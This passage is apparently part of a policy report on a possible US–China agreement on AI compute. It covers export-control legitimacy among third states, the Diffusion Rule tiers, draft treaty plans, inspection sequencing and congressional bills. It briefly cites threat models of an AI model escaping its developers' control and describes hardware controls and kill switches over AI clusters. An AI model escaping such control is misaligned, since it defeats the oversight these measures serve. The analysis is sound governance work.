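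## Would other states accept the terms as fair?

Washington and Beijing could not run a compute agreement alone. Malaysian officials would have to look for diverted servers, Singapore's police would have to trace shell companies, and other governments with large data centres would have to let someone count the chips. Most of these countries trade heavily with both China and the United States and have no frontier labs. How hard their governments work to enforce the agreement would depend partly on whether they think its terms are fair.

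Political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean the belief that a rule deserves obedience. In a 1999 article, Ian Hurd distinguished legitimacy from fear of punishment and self-interest, two other reasons for a state to comply. A state that complies out of fear may stop when it thinks nobody is watching, and one that complies out of self-interest may stop when it gets a better offer. If governments think a compute agreement is legitimate, its members can spend less on inspectors and inducements.

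Three features of an agreement are likely to matter most:

- Who made it. Governments that help to draft a rule can point out what their officials are unable to do, and they will later find it harder to dismiss the rule as a foreign imposition.
- Whether it binds its makers. If American companies have to report large training runs too, a Malaysian minister can tell local companies that they are not at a disadvantage. If American companies are exempt, local companies have a good argument for lax enforcement.
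- Whether its benefits are shared. A state that gets chips or cheap access to models through the agreement can lose them by cheating. A state that gets nothing has little to lose.

### China's case against supplier clubs

China has campaigned on all three points at the United Nations. In 2021 it sponsored a General Assembly resolution on international cooperation on peaceful uses of technology. The text expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and urged states to promote peaceful trade while still meeting their non-proliferation duties. In committee, 75 states voted for it, 55 against, and 43 abstained. Western governments objected that it would undermine the export-control groups. The Assembly adopted the resolution that December and another on the same subject in 2022.

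In the committee vote, many governments supported China's complaint, but more withheld their support. A Chinese resolution in July 2024 on helping developing countries build AI skills did much better, passing without a vote, with more than 140 sponsors and American support. Governments agree that poor countries should benefit from AI, but disagree on whether that requires suppliers to relax their controls.

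China makes the same case in its AI proposals. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes "exclusive groups" and disruption of the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", and calls for more representation for developing countries. The government's November 2025 white paper on arms control defends both non-proliferation and the right to peaceful uses. The government suggested Shanghai as the headquarters of its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization and left the details to talks with interested countries, which could give developing countries a say in the rules. Whether those rules would bind China would depend on what the members could ask of Chinese companies and whether anyone could check whether they complied.

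### China restricts exports too

China also uses scarce supplies as leverage. In April 2025 it began requiring licences to export seven rare earths, and some European makers of car parts stopped production lines because they could not get magnets. In October it announced that foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain products, even between two other countries, if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the products' value. It suspended the October rules a month later under its trade truce with the United States.

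Chinese officials describe these measures as lawful and defensive, but China wrote them alone, without consulting the countries they affected. They closely resemble the American controls that China criticises. The American rule of November 2026 has no minimum share. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule still applies to advanced American chips after a manufacturer has built them into a foreign product.

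China's restrictions on magnet exports weaken its claim to oppose export controls on principle, but they don't make the American chip controls fairer. A Brazilian manufacturer could lose access to Chinese magnets in one dispute and American chips in another. Governments of countries that depend on both suppliers have reason to want an agreement that limits what each can do, which neither China nor the United States has offered.

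### A test of tiered access

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the most ambitious attempt so far to set out who could have how many chips. It divided countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Top | The United States and 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Taiwan and ten EU members | No national limit |
| Middle | Most other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Brazil and Singapore | About 50,000 H100s per country for 2025–27, or double that with a government agreement |
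| Lowest | China, Russia and others under an American arms embargo, plus Macau | Presumption of denial |

The middle tier's limits had three exceptions. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year per buyer did not count towards them. A company from outside the lowest tier could apply for approval to install up to about 320,000 H100s in one middle-tier country by the end of 2027, if it met security standards. A cloud company from a top-tier country could apply for a single approval covering many countries, but it then had to keep at least 75% of its compute in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country.

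These terms favoured American companies. An American cloud provider with a million H100s could have put 70,000 of them in Malaysia, which is more than Malaysia's whole national allowance. Malaysians could have rented those chips, but an American company would have decided who got them and on what terms. The rule did require American providers to keep at least half of their compute in the United States, but that protected the American lead and did nothing to make their models safer.

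The rule also split the European Union, putting ten members in the top tier and 17 in the middle one. The day the rule came out, the European Commission expressed concern and said that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Poland, a NATO ally that hosts American troops, protested its place in the middle tier. The rule set out no steps for Poland to reach the top tier.

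In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, partly because it would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Morrison Foerster mentions protests from industry as well as from partners and allies, so unfairness to other countries was not the only reason. The administration also preferred to negotiate country by country, and Trump was announcing AI deals in the Gulf that same week. Such deals may please the governments that get them, but governments outside a private deal can't easily find out what the others received. Under the rule, the quotas were published, so Poland could compare its own with India's.

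The tiers formally ended in November 2026, when the new rule on rented compute repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the worldwide reach of its chip controls. The United States therefore dropped the quotas but can still set new ones.

### How did the five newly restricted countries respond?

In the November rule, the Commerce Department singled out Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Under the Diffusion Rule, all five were in the middle tier with well over a hundred other countries. Now a Malaysian data-centre company needs a licence to import chips that an American company operating in Malaysia can import without one.

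Singapore has been the most cooperative. Tham (2026), in *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, reports that the day after the announcement, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong offered to facilitate American checks on companies there. The offer was credible because BIS had already inspected Megaspeed's goods and documents in Singapore in June 2025. Wong also said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, though it would act against companies that used the country to evade them. Officials from the two governments agreed to work on "trusted access" to American technology for users in Singapore.

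Singapore's help has limits. Tham notes that it accounted for 22% of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Most went straight to other countries, so inspectors in Singapore could examine the invoices but not most of the chips. Wong's distinction also suggests that Singapore could do more if it joined a treaty and wrote its duties into law, because its police would then be enforcing Singapore's own rules.

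Malaysia has complied, with reservations. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and two days after the announcement its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said operators should follow the new rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

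By 1 December, the Malaysian authorities were struggling to enforce the rule. Johari asked parliament how Washington expected Malaysia to do so "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". AsiaOne's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for a list of the importers. Consulting Malaysia beforehand might have revealed this problem, since it was willing to help but lacked records.

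The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia could accept a condition that American companies making chips there export them only to the United States. But it would not agree to stop companies from China or anywhere else from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets (The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026)). The condition he described covers chips made in Malaysia, whereas the published rule covers advanced chips going into data centres. He was therefore stating a position for wider negotiations more than accepting or rejecting the licence requirement.

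Anwar also said Malaysia was going along with the American condition because it has "no other choice" if it wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. Malaysia is complying out of self-interest, and could stop if Huawei offered it enough good chips.

Brazil's objections have more to do with how Washington chose the countries. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises the rule for not explaining why Brazil is on the list. It suggests that the most likely reason is a project in the port of Pecém, where TikTok has planned a large data centre. President Lula's government began by assessing the impact, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips* (2026). Brazil could lose a good deal, since the rule could affect a supercomputer that the federal government wants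 to buy and private data centres that it is encouraging through a programme called Redata (Queiroz, *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio*, 2026).

The choice of countries may help China's diplomacy. By early 2025 Brazil and Indonesia were members of BRICS, the group of emerging economies that includes China, and Malaysia and Thailand were partner countries. Of the five, only Singapore had no formal link. Chinese officials can use BRICS meetings to argue to the other four that American controls are unfair to developing countries, though those governments will not necessarily side with China on AI.

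### Does selling access weaken the safety argument?

The US government has attached commercial terms to its chip controls, such as the 15% and 25% payments on sales to China. If officials decide that 10,000 chips would be dangerous in a particular buyer's hands, a payment doesn't make them less dangerous. If they decide that the sale is safe, the payment is a tax, and the safety judgement can still be sound. But when they are uncertain, the revenue gives the government a reason to approve the sale.

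American law partly guards against this danger. A 2018 statute forbids charging a fee for considering an export licence application, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. An AI agency could still reasonably charge every chip buyer the same small fee for inspections, whether or not it approved the sale. Other governments would have less reason to suspect its motives, because no member would profit from a lenient decision.

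Trading controls for tariff terms does more harm to the justification. In November 2025 Washington suspended the extension of its blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, while Beijing suspended its October rare-earth rules. If security required the extension, China's mineral policy did not change that. Defenders can reply that governments always weigh security against other interests, and that the United States needed the minerals for its own defence industry. That is a reasonable defence of a national policy but a poor reason for Brazil to enforce it, since Brazil would bear some of the cost while the United States kept whatever it got for lifting the controls.

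Trading chips for limits on AI training would be a different kind of deal, because the limits would reduce the danger that the chip controls were meant to address.

Brazil's case shows how commercial disputes make motives hard to judge. In the week after the chip rule, the United States blocked Brazil's first request for a World Trade Organization panel on American tariffs (Galão, 2026, *Governo Trump restringe venda de chips e ataca agronegócio do Brasil*). Trump also said he had demanded that the Philippines stop buying Brazilian food and buy American produce instead. Analysts told Galão's newspaper that the chip listing might be only the beginning of Washington's restrictions. No direct evidence links the listing to trade, and a Chinese-linked data centre at Pecém would fit the official reason. But a Brazilian official has grounds for suspicion, and Washington has not published an explanation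 that would dispel it. The BIS announcement does not help, because it combines national security with a commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology".

### Can an unequal rule still be accepted?

States can accept a rule because of its results even if the procedure behind it was unfair. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf calls this output legitimacy, as opposed to the input legitimacy that comes from taking part in making the rule. The NPT is openly unequal, yet nearly every state has joined it. Many members may think they are safer with few nuclear powers than with equal rights to the bomb.

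In 2004 the 15 members of the UN Security Council passed Resolution 1540, which requires every country to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and to control exports of related materials. Pakistan, then on the Council, objected to the Council legislating for the world but voted for the resolution. More than 180 states have since reported on their measures, though that number overstates compliance because filing a report is easier than policing exports. Still, the reporting suggests that governments can tolerate a rule they did not write if it also binds the states that wrote it and addresses a danger they share.

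Unequal clubs can also win over critics by admitting them. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven members to 48, including Brazil and China, both of which had once objected to such controls. By the time they joined, they had their own nuclear technology to export, and membership gave them a say in the rules.

An agreement on AI could benefit from both precedents, but only if other countries gain from what it achieves. Brazil would be safer if limits on training prevented a model from escaping its developers' control or helping someone make a biological weapon. It gains much less from a longer American lead over China, the aim that supporters of the current controls mention most often. Even if a safety rule worked, its benefit would be hard to show, because nobody can observe a disaster that did not happen. Published test results and incident reports would give other governments some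 evidence that the danger was real and that the limits reduced it.

China and the United States could also agree on limits and then use the Security Council to impose them on everyone else, if the other permanent members did not object. That would be much faster than negotiating with nearly 200 governments. But if the resolution exempted American and Chinese labs from the inspections it required elsewhere, Malaysian and Brazilian officials would have little reason to look hard for violations.

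## Which plans lead from denial to access, and could either side trust them?

Most proposals for a compute agreement describe the finished agreement in much more detail than the steps toward it. They differ over what China would have to do first, what it would get in return, and who would decide whether it had complied.

### Four plans

The most detailed plan is the 2025 draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. Members would have 120 days to move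 every group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s into declared facilities. The paper lists the loss of America's technological lead among the plan's drawbacks.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide system for stopping training runs above a threshold. Limits built into hardware, chip tracking, and legal controls on production and exports would together enforce the pause. The paper compares a chip that blocks an oversized run to an employer withholding payroll tax before paying a worker, and later inspections to a tax audit. It does not assume that governments are ready to agree to a pause.

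In a 2024 Lawfare article, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed Chips for Peace, named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. Member countries would regulate their own frontier AI and share the benefits of safe systems with other countries. They would also work together to keep non-members from undermining these efforts, using measures such as controls on chip exports and cloud computing access. O'Keefe wanted the United States and its allies to lead, so China would probably start as a non-member.

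Petrie and colleagues describe a more gradual path for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the secure processors that could check or limit what AI chips do. Companies would first adopt the technology to protect their models and satisfy American export rules. Later, a group of states could take over setting the processors' rules.

| Plan | What China does first | What China receives | Who judges compliance | What happens on a breach |
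|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft superintelligence agreement | Declares its chips and stops large training runs | Monitored chips, a veto and a halt by American labs | A technical body under a US–China council | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes |
| Pause button | Accepts training limits and chip tracking | Mainly the same limits on everyone else | Regulators, using audits and inspections | Hardware blocks the run, or regulators seize chips and fine the operator |
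| Chips for Peace | Regulates its frontier developers | A share in the benefits of safe AI | Members, by a method O'Keefe leaves largely open | Members restrict chips and cloud access |
| Flexible guarantees | Accepts chips with the added processor | Those chips, or private use of another country's model | The processor, under rules a group of states could set | The processor blocks the work, and tampering erases its keys |

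None of these plans seems to promise China a specific number of chips, and no plan published in 2026 appears to promise one in return for a defined amount of inspection. Salib's 2026 proposal to threaten throttling is more a negotiating strategy than a schedule of exchanges.

### Members may buy chips, but machines need a vote

Under the draft agreement, sales of monitored AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, while sales to non-members would have a presumption of denial. China could therefore end the denial by joining, an option it doesn't have under American export controls.

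Machines for making AI chips would be harder to buy. Each sale would need the agreement of the Executive Council, which at first would consist of only the United States and China. The council would consider how likely the buyer was to divert the machine or leave the agreement. According to the notes on the website If Anyone Builds It, chips usually last only a few years, while a factory can keep making them for many. A country could join, build up its chip industry with foreign machines, and then leave.

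If chips last four years and a member imports 100,000 a year, it will have 400,000 working chips after four years. If it then leaves and imports stop, it will have none four years later. A member that used imported machines to make 100,000 chips a year would still have 400,000 at that point if its factory kept running at full output. Output would fall each year without spare parts and specialist maintenance for the lithography machines, but the member would still have working chips for much longer than if it had only imported them.

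The rule on machines covers sales within a country as well as between countries, so Washington could stop SMIC from buying even Chinese machines to make AI chips, and Beijing could stop Intel from buying new machines from ASML. Both governments would have the same formal veto, but a freeze would suit the United States better because its suppliers already make far more chips. China would be giving up its drive for self-sufficiency in return for a supply of foreign chips, so it would need to be very confident that the supply would last.

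Non-members could still rent monitored chips in member countries, although the website's notes suggest that members could forbid this too. MIRI also proposes that members get technical help and access to the coalition's computing clusters, and that they ban imports of AI services from outsiders. Outsiders' chips would gradually wear out. These incentives might well persuade smaller countries, but they depend on China having already joined and helping to enforce the rules. China itself would have to join mainly out of fear of superintelligence, which the earlier illustration represents as r, the value China places on American restraint.

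### Who could punish the United States or China?

The same vetoes weaken enforcement. A member could ask for a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, and if the Executive Council approved it by consensus, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the draft agreement makes no exception for a council member under suspicion, so China and the United States could each block inspections on their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had violated the agreement.

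That leaves enforcement to individual members. The draft lets any member act alone against a project if it has credible evidence that the project is aimed at superintelligence, starting with sanctions if there is time. As a last resort, it permits cyberattacks and strikes on data centres, with a request that other members not treat these as aggression. This might work against a small country, but it is a dangerous way for two nuclear powers to settle a dispute about what happened in a data centre. A better rule would give each side a fixed number of inspections a year that the other could not veto.

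The terms for leaving are also hard to believe. A member would have to give 12 months' notice and then surrender or disable its large groups of AI chips and its machines for making advanced chips. An American president seems very unlikely to dismantle data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars because the country had left a treaty. A government that wanted to leave would probably stop complying instead.

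The draft's commentary mentions stronger measures, including switches that would let each side permanently shut down the other's large AI clusters. Each side would then hold the other's clusters hostage, which Schelling thought could help when compliance takes years. But the clusters would also be tempting targets in a crisis, and hackers would have a reason to look for the switches.

### A sequence with small stakes

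The draft includes a possible path to full membership. Washington and Beijing would first issue a joint declaration, then exchange confidential lists of data centres and notify each other of large training runs. They would test verification methods before the full agreement took effect. The draft does not mention easing export controls during these early stages, so China would hand over information for years before it received any chips.

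An exchange could begin sooner. The following sequence combines parts of several plans, with invented quantities:

1. Declaration. Each government lists its data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. The United States promises to add no chip controls for a year and not to use the list against smugglers. If China leaves out sites, the United States will have held back for a year and received a misleading list, though satellites would probably expose the largest omissions. If Washington uses the list to close smuggling routes, China loses suppliers and can't take the information back.
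2. Pilot inspection. Each country opens one data centre for six months so that engineers from both can test a network gateway and power sensors. If China tampers with the equipment, the United States loses time and China may learn how to defeat the checks. If the United States walks away, China has revealed how one of its sites works and received no chips. The same risks apply to the American site.
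3. Limited rental. The United States licenses a Malaysian company to rent 10,000 H100s to a Chinese developer that keeps each training run below 10^25 operations. At 40% of top speed on 8-bit numbers, the chips would reach that limit in about two weeks. If the developer continued and the host took a week to stop it, the run would exceed the limit by about half. If the United States cuts off the service, the developer loses an unfinished run but keeps its finished models.
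4. Monitored chips. China receives 50,000 H100-equivalents a year in quarterly deliveries, and inspectors from each country monitor declared sites in the other. If China expels the inspectors after a year, it keeps chips equal to about 2.5% of the compute it had at the end of 2025. If the United States stops deliveries, China keeps the chips but has exposed its data centres to a rival.
5. Larger quotas. The annual quota rises to 500,000, about 2% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2026. In return, China opens its chip factories, and both countries accept the same limit on training. If China defects after two years, it keeps a million H100-equivalents, half as much as its entire stock at the end of 2025. If the United States defects, China has given up the secrecy of its chip industry, and Huawei may have lost customers. A side that secretly broke the training limit could also pull ahead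 while the other obeyed.

The early steps are small so that neither side can gain much by cheating. Let B be what a government would gain by breaking its promise at one step, V the value of everything it expects from later steps, and δ the weight it places on the future. It does better by continuing if

δV > B

If a violation now is worth 2, future cooperation (V) is worth 10 and δ is 0.8, the government keeps to the agreement, because δV is 8, which is more than 2. But if it thinks the next president will cancel the agreement, V may fall to 2. δV is then only 1.6, and the government does better by violating. V also falls as a final delivery approaches, so quotas should renew every year without a fixed end. The ageing of chips helps, because it always gives a buyer some reason to want the next delivery.

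Small steps also take time. If the quota started at 50,000 and doubled each year, it would not pass 500,000 until the fifth year. By then Huawei might be making enough good chips for the offer to matter much less.

The order is unfair to China in one respect, because Washington can stop deliveries but Beijing can't take back information it has disclosed. The United States could reduce this problem by putting something at risk first, for instance by placing the first 50,000 chips under a joint seal in a Singapore warehouse before China declared its sites. An agreed third party would release them if China passed the checks. At $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $1.5 billion and would lose value in storage, and that cost would help make the American promise believable.

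Flexible guarantees might help at the fourth step, if engineers can make them secure by then. Petrie and colleagues include "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible basic rules for such chips. For example, a chip could always be allowed to run an approved hospital system, even during a dispute, but need permission from both countries to join a large training run. China would have less to fear from a cut-off, and the United States would still have some control over training.

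They also suggest a benefit that needs fewer chips. An American developer could place a model on protected hardware in China, where Chinese users could run it privately but not copy or modify it. Beijing could keep this access permanently. The offer is more generous than an ordinary subscription, but China has good models of its own and would probably ask for chips as well.

### What would Congress allow?

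An American president can't promise much if Congress forbids the delivery. Four bills matter most:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. It would leave the H200 under case-by-case review. The version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in January 2026 would also give Congress 30 days to review a proposed licence and try to block it, much as it does with arms sales.
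- The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that exported AI chips remain in authorised places.
- The MATCH Act would push American allies to restrict more chipmaking equipment bound for China.
- The Remote Access Security Act, the House-passed bill on rented compute, was still waiting for the Senate in mid-November, MacCarthy reports.

Legislators have been trying to attach the first three to the annual defence bill. China denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In early November it was still only possible that the bill would include the measures (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The scandal over Nvidia's Jensen Huang then strengthened support in both parties. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee,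 backed the measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described him as the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, and expected negotiators to release the full defence package within days.

None of the four was law by 4 December, and the final wording could still change. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three measures have a good chance of becoming law. A presidential veto might not stop them, since Congress overrode Trump's December 2020 veto of the defence bill.

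If the 18-month ban became law in December 2026, it would last until at least June 2028. Unless the final text contained a waiver, the president could not offer China Blackwell chips before then. He could still offer H200s, and he could license rented compute under the November rule if the new laws left that power intact. The first three steps of the sequence would therefore remain possible. The fourth could begin with H200s, which would be about four years old by 2028.

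After the ban, the president might regain much of his freedom to license chip sales. If the final bill follows the model of arms sales, Congress could stop a licence only by passing a resolution, which the president could veto. Opponents would then need two-thirds of both houses to override him. A president could probably still trade chips for limits on AI, but it would take a lot of political capital.

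The bills would affect the parts of an exchange differently. The MATCH Act fits the draft agreement's cautious approach to chipmaking machines. The Chip Security Act would make location checks more widespread, and a later agreement could use them, though China would first encounter them as a tool of American enforcement. The Remote Access Security Act might even make conditional rental easier, because giving the government clear authority to restrict a service also gives it clearer authority to license that service on conditions.

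Some limits on the president can strengthen assurance, because a promise that one president makes alone can be cancelled by the next. Suppose a promise of chips has a 70% chance of surviving each change of president. Its chance of surviving two changes is 49%, just under the 50% that China needed in the earlier example, even when it badly wanted the chips. If Congress wrote the exchange into law, with a stated quota for stated conduct, later presidents would find it harder to abandon. The bills weaken assurance if they make denial durable without saying how China could end it.

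Even a treaty might not be enough to make American promises believable to China. The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the treaty had no expiry date. American promises are most believable when China would keep something valuable even if they failed, such as chips it had already received.

### Would China keep its side?

China's leaders don't face elections or a hostile legislature, so they can make a promise quickly and keep it for decades. They can also break one quickly. A broken American promise would often become public, but China has few independent courts, journalists or opposition politicians to expose one, so it might stay secret.

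China's record of keeping its promises is mixed. It appears to have kept its nuclear promise on Iran, but it kept its missile promises much less well. In September 2015 Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security researchers observed fewer Chinese attacks on American companies over the following months, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

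The 2020 trade deal is a useful case because anyone could count the results. China promised to buy $200 billion more in American goods and services over two years than it would have at 2017 levels. The economist Chad Bown found that it bought only 58% of the total it had committed to, and so none of the extra $200 billion. The pandemic explains part of the shortfall, and some of the targets were unrealistic from the start. But the deal also contained no automatic consequence for missing them. A compute agreement could make each chip delivery depend on the last inspection, so that a missed inspection would delay the next shipment without a new political decision.

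These cases suggest that Washington should ask for conduct it can observe and should not offer concessions for a general promise of restraint. China could also make its promises more credible by putting something at risk. It might agree to keep some of its chips in a third country that could lock the building where they are housed after a violation, another option in the draft agreement. Chinese officials would reasonably ask American companies to do the same.

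### The case for no exchange

Many people in Washington would rather not bargain with China over chips. Nicholas Burns, a former ambassador to China, has called for a "complete ban" on selling advanced chips there, and Chris McGuire, who worked on the controls under Biden, wants to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips (MacCarthy quotes both). In *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, Scissors and Wong (2026) argue that the United States can't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes that China exploits.

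The best reason to deny China chips without offering them in exchange for an agreement is that chips are hard to take back. Inspectors might miss a site with 10,000 H100s, and China might break its promise after the chips had arrived. An offer might also lead Beijing to hold out for more, as the H20 episode may have done. And selling chips would shrink the lead in compute that Parrack thinks lets American labs slow down.

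This case is strongest for chipmaking machines and for large deliveries of the newest chips. It is weaker for a pilot inspection or 10,000 rented chips, because the possible loss is small. A supporter of permanent denial also has to explain what happens when a Chinese lab reaches a dangerous capability anyway.

### The case for lifting controls first

MacCarthy and Carl Schonander argued the reverse in a Brookings article in the summer of 2026. They favour relaxing the controls, which MacCarthy calls "a policy of the past". Chatham House would rely less on the controls but doesn't call for ending them. It prefers several layers of restriction, including compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on who can use a model and for what. It also points out that allies such as the Netherlands and Japan can't plan around a policy that keeps changing.

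Lifting the controls first would test whether China's suspicion of safety talks comes from the controls, as their critics believe. If Beijing responded by accepting inspectors, both sides would gain. But Beijing rationed the H200 even when it could have had more, so a larger supply might not create much goodwill. If China bought the chips and offered nothing in return, Washington would have lost most of its leverage and could not recall the chips.

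A smaller concession would carry less risk. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced, without first requiring a signed agreement, that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not do so either. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a ban on such tests that August. The announcement was not the only cause, since negotiators had been working on a ban for years. But it showed that Kennedy was serious about a ban, and he could have reversed it if the Soviet Union had resumed testing.

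Rented compute is the nearest equivalent for AI. Washington could license a modest amount for Chinese developers who publish their safety tests, announce that the licences will continue as long as they keep publishing, and invite Beijing to open one data centre in return. If Beijing refused, Washington could let the licences expire, having supplied some computing time but no chips.
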